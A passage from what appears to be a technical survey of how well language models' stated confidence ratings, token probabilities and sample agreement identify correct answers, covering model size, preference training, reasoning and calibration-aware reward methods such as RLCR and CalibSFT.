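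The closest evidence on self-ratings concerns moods. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) had eight open models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were on a scale from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with probes of the models' activations. Across 32,000 answers, the expected rating for happiness correlated at 0.44 with the probe at the start of the answer, compared with 0.35 for the most likely digit and 0.31 for a sampled one. The expected rating also correlated better with the probe for interest and focus, but for impulsivity the three correlations hardly differed.

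The ratings were much less closely related to the same probe's reading of the model's previous response, taken before the question. Where Martorell and Bianchi found a clear positive association, the probe's reading explained on average 2.0% of the variation in ratings when taken before the question and 13.6% when taken after it. Averaging may therefore measure a model's reaction to the question more precisely without revealing much about its state beforehand. Ratings of correctness may behave differently, since Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence ratings depend partly on something the model computed before it was asked for a rating.

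## Stated ratings and token scores compared on the same answers

Researchers who compared the two kinds of score have reached conflicting conclusions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found the probabilities more accurate, especially on less common questions. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) got better results from agreement among several sampled answers than from stated confidence. Much of this conflict arises because the three groups used similar names for different measurements.

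### What the conflicting papers measured

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on questions from TriviaQA, the science set SciQ and TruthfulQA. They compared the models' written numerical ratings with sample counts because many commercial services did not provide token probabilities. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's probability. They also estimated P(True) by counting sampled replies.

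When a model gave one guess and its probability in the same reply, the stated probability had a lower ECE than the sample counts in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.024 for the stated probability and 0.078 for the sample counts. The wording of the request made a larger difference. On SciQ, the ECE of GPT-3.5's stated probability fell from 0.234 to 0.065 when the model gave four guesses with a probability for each. It rose to 0.340 when the model gave its probability in a second message, which is worse than the 0.256 for the sample counts.

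The advantage of stated confidence also shrinks when the measure depends on ranking. Tian and colleagues report the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of answers accepted, with the most confident accepted first. On this measure, stated confidence did better in only 8 of the 15 combinations, and four of those eight were on TruthfulQA. The comparison is also imperfect because the area depends partly on how many answers are right, and the two methods scored different answers. One scored the most common of ten samples, and the other scored a single guess.

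Ni and colleagues scored each answer by averaging the negative log-probabilities of its tokens, which gives the same ranking as length-normalized likelihood. The model stated its confidence as a single word, "certain" or "uncertain", so they had to turn the token score into a yes-or-no label to compare the two. They chose the threshold that worked best on a fifth of the questions from the same dataset, which gave the token score an advantage that the stated labels did not have.

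The table compares that threshold with a trivial rule that gives every answer the same label, whichever is right more often. It shows how often each method's labels correctly identified whether an answer was right or wrong. Natural Questions contains real search queries. One of the other two datasets asks for a celebrity's parent, which is relatively easy, and the other asks for the child of a named parent, which is much harder.

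| Model and questions | Stated label | Token score with threshold | Same label for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 45% | 73% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 63% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, Natural Questions | 52% | 66% | 60% |
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions | 53% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, parents | 64% | 68% | 55% |
| ChatGPT, parents | 62% | 77% | 58% |
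| GPT-3.5 Instruct, children | 72% | 86% | 85% |
| ChatGPT, children | 68% | 88% | 87% |

Ni and colleagues conclude that models are better at recognizing what they know on less common questions, because both kinds of label matched more often there. The last column suggests that the labels matched more often simply because the models got about 85% of the questions about children wrong, which made a low score nearly always appropriate. For the two open models, the token score beat calling every answer uncertain by 14 to 19 percentage points on the common questions, but by only about one point on the uncommon ones.

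Which signal scores higher can also depend on the measure. Balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, is 0.66 for Mistral's stated labels and 0.57 for its token score. For ChatGPT the order is reversed, with 0.57 for the stated labels and 0.65 for the token score. These figures don't show that Mistral's stated labels are better, because a threshold chosen for balanced accuracy would probably help the token score, but they do show that Mistral's 72% against 63% is weak evidence of how well either signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

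Xiong and colleagues measured how often sampled answers agreed with an original answer. This score is close to what Tian and colleagues called a probability, so the two papers seem to contradict each other. When GPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning, agreement among five samples had an average AUROC of 0.73 over five tasks, compared with 0.56 for the confidence stated in one reply. The largest gain was on GSM8K's math problems, from 0.55 to 0.93.

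Xiong and colleagues' calibration results fit those of Tian and colleagues much better. They also tried Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for several guesses with probabilities. A single reply to that prompt had an average ECE of 0.178, slightly better than the 0.187 for agreement among five samples, but it ranked answers less well than agreement did, with an AUROC of only 0.65.

The type of question probably matters too. When a model makes arithmetic mistakes in different places, its wrong answers vary and agreement is low, but a model that has learned a false fact can repeat it in every sample. Agreement helped much less on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, where AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.61. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* notes that the number of samples also limits how fine the score can be. Five samples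 can't distinguish an answer the model gives 85% of the time from one it gives 90% of the time.

### One answer, several token scores

Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects of MMLU, for 20 settings in total. Each model wrote a short guess and a probability in one reply, using the prompt from Tian and colleagues. Kim and Kang then kept the guess, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, and calculated the guess's length-normalized likelihood after different texts, so changes in the likelihood could not come from changes in the answer.

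Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. The token score averaged 0.568 when the guess followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Using the original prompt improved the token score's ranking in all 20 settings. The token score overtook stated confidence in 13 of them, including 8 where the 95% intervals excluded a tie both before and after the change. The same effect appeared in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

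Under ECE the winner also changed in 8 settings, but not always in the same direction. The token score's average ECE was almost identical in the two contexts, 0.309 and 0.308, but the errors were in opposite directions. The scores were below the model's accuracy in 18 settings after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. Low scores are better calibrated when a model is usually wrong, so the better context depended on accuracy. The original prompt gave better calibration in 8 of the 10 settings where the model got more than half the questions right, and the bare question did in every setting where it got fewer than half right.

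Kim and Kang added the parts of the prompt one at a time to find out which was responsible. They also tried "Answer:" and "Guess:" as the word just before the guess.

| Text before the guess | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Mean token score after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.229 |
| Request for a short answer | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.582 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.663 |
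| Full prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.732 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for a short answer. Asking for a probability raises the token score but hardly changes the ranking after "Guess:".

A likely reason is that chat models tend to answer questions in full sentences. Suppose a model begins nine out of ten replies to "What is 952 − 55?" with a word such as "The". The first token of a bare "897" can then have a probability of at most 0.1, even if the model always gives 897 as the result. The score mostly measures how likely the model is to skip the opening words, which has little to do with whether the answer is right. Asking for a short answer removes much of that variation.

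The results for multiple-choice questions fit this explanation. Asking for a letter left little room for different wording, and adding a request for confidence changed the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average and never changed which method had the higher AUROC. The shift was also smaller in base models, which have had no chat training, and it went in either direction. However, several of these models often ignored the requested format, so the analysis excluded many of their answers.

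The original prompt also gives higher token scores to the answers it produced than to other answers. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers using only the request for a short answer. The two sets had almost the same average token score when scored after the bare question, but the answers from the full prompt scored 0.187 higher when both sets were scored after that prompt. A search that generates candidates with several prompts would therefore give some candidates an unfair advantage if it scored them all under one of those prompts.

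In the second set, token scores had an AUROC of 0.775 under the prompt that produced the answers, 0.730 under the full prompt and 0.573 after the bare question. How the contexts rank therefore depends on which prompt produced the answer, although the bare question was worst in both sets.

The grading rule can also affect the comparison. The main analysis counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match reduced average accuracy from 49% to 39% over the 15 settings without TruthfulQA. After the bare question, this moved the ECE comparison by 0.181 in favor of the token score, although neither score had changed. The token scores had mostly been too low and the stated ratings too high, so reducing the measured accuracy brought it closer to the token scores.

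Another mistake is to score the reference answer instead of the model's own, because a system that already had the reference answer would not need a confidence score. After the original prompt, the reference answer's token score had an AUROC of 0.783, higher than the 0.757 for the model's answer.

### Which tokens belong to the answer

When an answer is part of a longer output, the choice of which tokens to score matters as much as the choice of prompt. Alves and Vermeersch had a model with 2 billion parameters write a short answer and a detailed one in a fixed format. The geometric mean of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.80 over the short answer alone, but only 0.64 over the whole output, because four-fifths of the tokens were formatting or the detailed answer, whose predictability depends largely on wording.

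Stated confidence took 8 distinct values and had an AUROC of 0.57, which was worse than either version, although its ECE of 0.07 was better than the short answer's 0.11. If 90% of accepted answers had to be correct, a system could accept 72% of all answers using the token score and none using stated confidence. With a target of 95%, the token score's share fell to 15%, so it too ranked many wrong answers near the top.

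The two scores did not cover exactly the same answers, because asking for confidence required a separate run. Accuracy was 80% with the request and 81% without it, too small a difference to explain a gap of 0.23 in AUROC. Confidence judgments made in a separate call, after a short written reason, had an AUROC of 0.72, which was better than those made in the same reply but still worse than the short answer's token score. On six other question sets, the token score averaged 0.73 and stated confidence 0.60.

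The program enforces the fixed format by setting the probability of forbidden tokens to zero during generation and rescaling the rest. Scores taken during generation can therefore reflect this restriction as well as the model, so Alves and Vermeersch used teacher forcing to get the probabilities without it.

Finding the right span to score is harder for reasoning steps than for short answers. In the subtraction example, the wrong candidate is "5 is still left over, so subtract it: 892 − 5 = 887". The mistake is in deciding to subtract, and a score that leaves out those words would miss it. The final number should have a high probability given the words before it, because 892 − 5 is 887.

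### Ratings and likelihoods for plausible sentences

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration of how ties affect the comparison. It tested the everyday knowledge of 20 open models, with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, on 4,374 items. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who then turns left or right. "The piano is right of Ali" makes sense only if Ali turned left, and a second sentence makes sense only if Ali turned right. The model has to score each sentence higher after the matching context than after the other one.

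One study compared the likelihood a model assigned to a sentence with the model's written rating of the sentence's plausibility from 1 to 5. The researchers gave the models two examples and allowed only valid ratings as output. Likelihood gave better results for nearly every model, and the advantage was greater for smaller models. The best model was right 80% of the time using likelihoods, while people were right 95% of the time using the 1-to-5 scale.

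Many models gave everything the same rating. Counting ties as half correct kept these models at 50%, but without that credit, scores from ratings fell sharply. Llama 3 70B, which had the best ratings, scored 59% with them and 78% with likelihoods. MPT-7B scored 2% with ratings and 73% with likelihoods.

This test is unusually favorable to likelihood. It compares the same sentence after two contexts, so sentence length and rare words affect both scores in much the same way. A search usually compares different candidates after the same problem, and differences in their length and wording can outweigh differences in correctness. The researchers also supplied the sentences, and most of the models were base models, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current chat model rates its own work.

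### What holds under other metrics and prompts

Stated confidence is not always better calibrated than token scores. In Kim and Kang's 20 settings, it had an average ECE of 0.433. It was worse calibrated than the token score in every context they used for the main comparison, even though they used a prompt from the paper that had found the opposite. Alves and Vermeersch found stated confidence better calibrated, but only because it stayed near the model's overall accuracy.

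There is better support for the claim that token likelihood ranks short answers more accurately than stated confidence, if the score covers only the answer and is computed after the prompt that produced it. The claim fails when the answer is scored after a bare question. When both conditions were met, token likelihood beat stated confidence in at least 13 of Kim and Kang's 20 settings. Its average advantage was a modest 0.055, much smaller than the one Alves and Vermeersch found. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a similar advantage for confidence computed from token probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75 compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence.

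Stated confidence can still contain information that the token score lacks. In the same paper, each signal helped predict when a model would decline to answer, partly independently of the other. This extra information may not help identify correct answers, since Kumaran's later experiments suggest that it may reflect commitment to an answer instead. Ni and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.13 to 0.38 between the two signals, but a stated label with two possible values produces so many ties that a high correlation was hardly possible.

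In the studies that compared them, agreement among sampled answers ranks answers better than a single stated rating does, particularly on multi-step problems. None of the studies here establishes that agreement also ranks the same answers better than a well-measured token likelihood. Measuring agreement requires several generations instead of one.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models or chat models released by 2023. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' technical reports for nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some models gave good stated ratings on ConfidenceBench, which shows that results from small models don't necessarily apply to the strongest ones, but that test did not include a token score for comparison.

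### Mistakes that the author and the judge share

On ConfidenceBench, models could recognize which questions were hard, but that ability doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question. Kim and Kang tested how well stated confidence helps with that choice. They placed a supplied answer after "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability.

On average, the models gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Their confidence in the reference answer was higher in 32% of pairs, equal in 46% and lower in 22%. Counting each tie as half a point gives a score of 0.55, barely above chance and far below the AUROC of 0.702 across questions. The models could recognize an absurd answer, giving an average confidence of only 0.18 to a reply taken from an unrelated question.

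These pairs were harder than average because they came from questions that at least one other model had got wrong. Some of the supposedly wrong answers may have been acceptable. When Kim and Kang used only answers that the test itself listed as wrong, the difference rose to 0.083, which is still small.

Wording had a larger effect than correctness. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative. When Kim and Kang supplied that alternative as the correct answer, the models gave it slightly less confidence than the wrong answer from the other model. Stated confidence here depended on phrasing as well as meaning, although independence from phrasing is often claimed as one of its advantages.

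On questions they had answered incorrectly, the models also gave their own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the reference answer. The prompt did not include the source of any answer. Kim and Kang suggest that the models may favor an answer because it matches what they would generate, whether or not they recognize it as their own.

Models are more overconfident in an answer when it is marked as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared confidence in the same answers when they appeared as the model's reply and in the user's message. Calibration was better in every case when the answer was in the user's message. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would be expected to have the opposite effect. The paper recommends putting an answer in the user's message before asking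 the model to rate it. This is easy to do, but it removes only the effect of apparent authorship. A model that has learned something false will still use it to judge the answer.

Like stated confidence, token likelihood can be high for wrong answers, because common mistakes also get high probabilities. In Kim and Kang's data, the token score under the original prompt averaged 0.83 for right answers and 0.66 for wrong ones. Stated confidence averaged 0.91 for right answers and 0.81 for wrong ones.

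Sampling more answers doesn't help when the same mistake appears in most of them. In Tian and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, confidence based on sample counts had an ECE between 0.40 and 0.46 for all five models. Asking for four guesses with probabilities made the models less confident and reduced the ECE of stated confidence for every model. It did not improve the area under the accuracy curve for any of them, so they were no better at identifying which answers to trust.

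## How reliability changes with model size and training

Larger models answer more questions correctly. They may also be better at rating their correct answers above their wrong ones, which AUROC measures, and better calibrated, which ECE measures, but higher accuracy alone guarantees neither. If a model always states a confidence of 0.9 and its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, its ECE falls from 0.4 to zero, but its AUROC stays at 0.5 because every answer gets the same rating.

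### Four sizes with the same training

Kadavath and colleagues studied base models, which learn only to continue text and get no later training as assistants. The four models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They had the same training setup and amount of training text, so they differed almost only in size.

On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases, and including five worked examples in the prompt improved calibration further. Higher accuracy alone does not explain the gain, because across the tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, calibration was not noticeably better on tasks with higher accuracy. Size also did not remove the bias against "none of the above", which the 52-billion-parameter model still had after 20 examples.

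The models assigned a P(True) to their own answers to trivia, arithmetic, grade-school math, programming problems and passages with a missing word. On most tasks, larger models were better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Even the largest model needed examples from the task to be well calibrated. Without them, it assigned a P(True) above 0.5 to almost all of its arithmetic answers.

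The researchers also had each model judge answers written by models of the other sizes. Larger models were better judges. They were also better at judging their own answers, even though answers from larger models are harder to judge.

Kadavath and colleagues also infer that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them, because accuracy among answers with P(True) above 0.5 exceeded overall accuracy by more in larger models. But this margin can grow without any improvement in judgment. For example, suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 2% of all answers are right, accuracy among accepted answers is 7.5%, a gain of 5.5 points. If 40% are right, it is 73%, a gain of 33 points.

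The Brier score is misleading in the opposite direction. The smallest models failed nearly every programming problem, and a model that is right 2% of the time can get a Brier score of 0.02 by giving every answer a confidence of zero. On such tasks, the Brier score did not improve with model size, although the larger models' confidence scores were more useful.

One token score got worse as models grew. Kadavath and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and used the entropy, or spread, of those answers to predict which problems the model could solve. On programming problems, the AUROC of this score fell because larger models wrote many different correct programs.

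The paper charts its results by model size. Its one table of scores covers the 52-billion-parameter model and a related measure, P(IK), which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues used labeled answers to train the model to predict P(IK). After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.62 on grade-school math. Adding three other kinds of task to the training raised the math AUROC to 0.75. P(IK) is a score for the question rather than for a particular answer, so it cannot be used to rank different answers to the same question.

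### Near-maximum ratings in small models

Small assistant models mostly write very high numbers when asked for their confidence. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of the readable ratings were 95 or higher, with a range of 72.4% to 96.8% across models. Cacioli's later study of Gemma 3 4B reports this share as over 90% for models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which is true of the average but not of every model.

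The experiment's screening procedure also classified all seven models' ratings as invalid, but this finding is less useful because the procedure can reject informative ratings. It counts every rating of 50 or more as high confidence, and it rejects a model if more than 95% of its ratings are high or more than 95% are low. Scorer B from the first section, which gave right answers 0.99 and wrong ones 0.95, would fail despite ranking every right answer above every wrong one. The seven models were far from perfect, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.68, but most of the ratings contained some information.

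Verbal labels did not help, probably because the prompt included an instruction to classify confidence in "the answer above" but no instruction to give an answer first. Accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models.

### Comparing sizes within a family

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested stated confidence in eleven models on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA. The Qwen2.5 family covers the widest range of sizes:

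| Parameters | Science: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

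ECE fell mainly because accuracy rose toward ratings that were already high. If a model is overconfident at every rating, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its mean confidence. For the science questions, those sums are 0.83, 0.88, 0.98, 0.92 and 0.94. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 58 points and mean confidence by about 11. Shen gives the same explanation and reports a median rating between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets.

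Ranking, measured by AUROC, improved much less. It was close to chance up to 1.5 billion parameters and reached only 0.63 to 0.66 at 14 billion. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the science questions right and had a low calibration error (ECE of 0.068), but its ranking was near chance, with an AUROC of 0.509.

The Llama comparison combines Llama 3.2 at 1 and 3 billion parameters with Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. A difference between the largest model and the other two could come from the release instead of the size. Even within one release, a developer may train each size differently, so Shen's figures can't isolate size as well as Kadavath and colleagues' can.

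Written ratings seem to change in larger models. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) tested models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on judging whether one sentence follows from another and on recognizing paraphrases. The two smaller models stated an average confidence of about 99% on both tasks, while the largest was not severely overconfident. Confidence computed from token probabilities did not follow this pattern. By ECE, the smaller models were better calibrated on the first task and worse on the second.

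### How preference training distorts probabilities

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in two steps. They first train it on example replies (supervised fine-tuning). They then train it to produce replies that people prefer, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for replies that people would probably choose.

The first step uses the same loss as base training, a proper scoring rule. The model minimizes it by giving each next token the probability with which it occurs. But when training rewards preferred replies, a model that only maximizes reward will always give the reply people prefer, even if they prefer it only 60% of the time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a similar explanation, "preference collapse", in which the model neglects alternatives that may also be correct.

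In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked very badly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. For example, if the chosen option has a logit 5 higher than each of three others, its probability is 0.98. Dividing the logits by 2.5 reduces the gap to 2 and the probability to 0.71.

A single temperature can correct a model's calibration on several tests only if training has multiplied the gaps between logits by roughly the same factor on all of them. If training has changed the order of the options, no temperature can restore it. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature could not undo.

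The same method often fails on stated ratings. Shen converted each rating to log odds and divided by a temperature, which cannot move a rating from above 0.5 to below it. So no temperature can calibrate a model that always states more than 0.5 but is right less than half the time. For Gemma 3 1B on the science questions, the best temperature reduced ECE only from 0.687 to 0.262. Platt scaling, which can also shift all the ratings downward, reduced it to 0.030.

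Later work supports the view that preference training harms calibration more than supervised fine-tuning does. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one trained further with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was also more sensitive to question phrasing than the base version.

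*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found, contrary to Kadavath and colleagues, that calibration depends little on size, with base models well calibrated even at 1 billion parameters or fewer. But the newer paper groups answers by meaning, while Kadavath and colleagues used the probabilities of lettered options. The results may differ because small base models are bad at the lettered format.

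### Long reasoning and stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistant models built on the same base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set.

That count is probably too high. The published results for two different models, QwQ and the thinking mode of Qwen3, are identical to three decimals in all 16 columns. This looks like a copying error, and it puts at least six of the 36 combinations in doubt. The other comparisons still favor reasoning. On trivia questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was only one point more accurate than the ordinary version, but its ECE was 0.029, compared with 0.084, and its AUROC was 0.777, compared with 0.675. On another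 set of factual questions, it was seven points less accurate but still had the better ECE and AUROC.

Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning passages and asked for new ratings to find out which parts of the reasoning help. For a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, removing dead ends and alternative answers raised ECE on trivia from 0.042 to 0.161 and lowered AUROC from 0.782 to 0.734. This edit kept only the text that supported the final answer, so a wrong answer would also have looked better supported. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" also raised ECE, to 0.109, but improved AUROC to 0.837. The hedging seems to have lowered the ratings without improving how they ranked the answers.

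Ordinary models also gave better ratings after seeing three examples of such reasoning. Making a reasoning model continue past its natural stopping point did not reliably help. Reasoning models had a greater advantage at larger sizes.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on another model's written reasoning with models that had also had reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The table shows their results on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with five runs each, and on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

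| Model | AIME: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 5.3% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, learned from written reasoning | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 7.3% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-32B, with reinforcement learning added | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 6.8% | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 21.4% | 0.515 | 0.695 |
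| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 29.7% | 0.324 | 0.705 |

The large drop in ECE on AIME again comes mostly from higher accuracy. The Qwen model that learned from written reasoning was more confident than the ordinary one, with a mean confidence (accuracy plus ECE) of about 0.90 compared with 0.85. Only Skywork's ratings were clearly lower, at about 0.70. The AUROC figures are better evidence that reasoning helps, because they show right solutions getting higher ratings than wrong ones.

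On SimpleQA, AUROC hardly changed in any comparison, and for the smaller models ECE got worse or stayed the same. But Yoon and colleagues found that ECE clearly improved on trivia with the same two Qwen models, from 0.129 to 0.042. Question difficulty probably explains much of the conflict. Both models answered over 70% of the trivia questions correctly but under 10% of the SimpleQA questions. Reasoning models still rarely state a confidence below 55%.

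Refusals also distort the SimpleQA comparison, because Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only for questions that a model attempted. Across two sets of factual questions, the ordinary Qwen model declined 2,492 questions and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B declined 76. The reasoning model was therefore evaluated on many questions that the ordinary model had declined.

Written reasoning can also harm calibration when confidence comes from agreement among sampled answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models were calibrated on math when they answered immediately but not when they reasoned first.

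### Rewards for correct answers

Reasoning training often gives the model 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that this encourages confident guessing, since a wrong guess loses no points. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models' confidence rises during such training and their overconfidence gets worse. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) attributes this overconfidence to training updates that depend only on the reward.

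These findings seem to contradict Zeng and colleagues, who found better calibration after reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports a test on Qwen3-8B that helps explain why both results can occur. After training with rewards for correct answers only, the model's ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.315 on math but rose from 0.469 to 0.515 on general questions. Mean confidence, estimated as before, rose on both. Accuracy rose enough to offset this on math but fell slightly on general questions.

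*Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes a method called RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

If an answer is correct with probability $p$, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence $p$, which gives $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This increases with $p$, so training still favors answers that are more likely to be correct. If the reward were the penalty alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence.

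### Training the rating before reinforcement learning

RLCR can only reward ratings that the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three recent models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning makes a rating more or less likely in proportion to how often the model already writes it, so low ratings have little chance of becoming more common.

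The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer gets a target confidence, which is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The training data contain equal numbers of answers for each target value. The model learns ratings from all of these answers but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

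The table shows averages over eight math sets and eight general sets for Qwen3-8B. All the training questions were math.

| Training | Math: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | General: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR alone | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
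| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

On general questions, CalibSFT alone greatly improved ECE but made ranking worse. It improved ranking outside math only when combined with reinforcement learning. RLCR alone raised AUROC on math from 0.719 to 0.824, which fits poorly with the paper's suggestion that clustered ratings keep RLCR from learning to separate right answers from wrong ones.

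The improvement also appears in a score computed from token probabilities. After the model has written "0." at the start of its confidence rating, the program reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits and uses them to take a weighted average of the midpoints of the digits' ranges, so that an 8 counts as 0.85. With RLCR alone, this score had an AUROC of 0.836 on math and 0.697 on general questions. With CalibSFT before RLCR, the AUROCs were 0.877 and 0.715. These figures are slightly better than those for the written ratings, but after both stages the written ratings had the lower ECE. The paper does not report the digit score for the original model or for CalibSFT alone.

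Generating the 50 answers per question took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 for RLCR itself, although several training runs can use the same data. Generating ten answers per question takes about 32 GPU-hours.

Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B also shows why the training data must include low ratings. The first attempt used only questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so nearly all the target ratings were high, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. A second attempt, which Cacioli had not planned in advance, used all the questions and reached an AUROC of 0.774. However, almost all the model's ratings were then either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

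That paper also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for what it calls self-consistency over ten samples. The self-consistency score is the number of samples that match the answer key, so it can't be computed when the right answer is unknown.

### Do small models need token scores?

A common rule of thumb is to use token scores for small models and to ask large ones for a numerical rating. Direct evidence supports the advice for small models. Before its extra training, Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.554 for stated confidence and 0.701 for the entropy of its first answer token. Alves and Vermeersch found a similar gap in a model with 2 billion parameters. However, first-token entropy depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer sampled from that prompt and can't help choose between them.

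Even for small models, whether stated confidence or the token score ranks answers better depends on how the token score is computed. In Kim and Kang's tests of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, stated confidence ranked answers better than a token score computed after the bare question. Training also matters. After CalibSFT and RLCR, an 8-billion-parameter model's written ratings ranked math answers almost as well as its digit probabilities did.

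The second half of the rule, about larger models, has mostly indirect support. Some large models use more of the rating scale, and reasoning improves the ranking of math solutions. But Dai and Wang found that recent large models' ratings cluster heavily, and ffrench-Constant found that the most accurate model on ConfidenceBench was not the best calibrated. Neither study compared the ratings with token scores from the same models. Ivanova and colleagues did make that comparison in a larger model, Llama 3 70B, and contrary to the rule, it did much better with likelihoods than with written ratings. But their test favored likelihood and used an older model, so it remains unclear whether the strongest current models still rank their answers better by token probabilities.

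## What a search needs from its scores

Most of the scores discussed so far apply to finished answers, which are either right or wrong. A guided search has to score unfinished solutions. Whether the steps so far are correct can differ from how likely the solution is to reach the right answer, as it did for the step 955 − 58.

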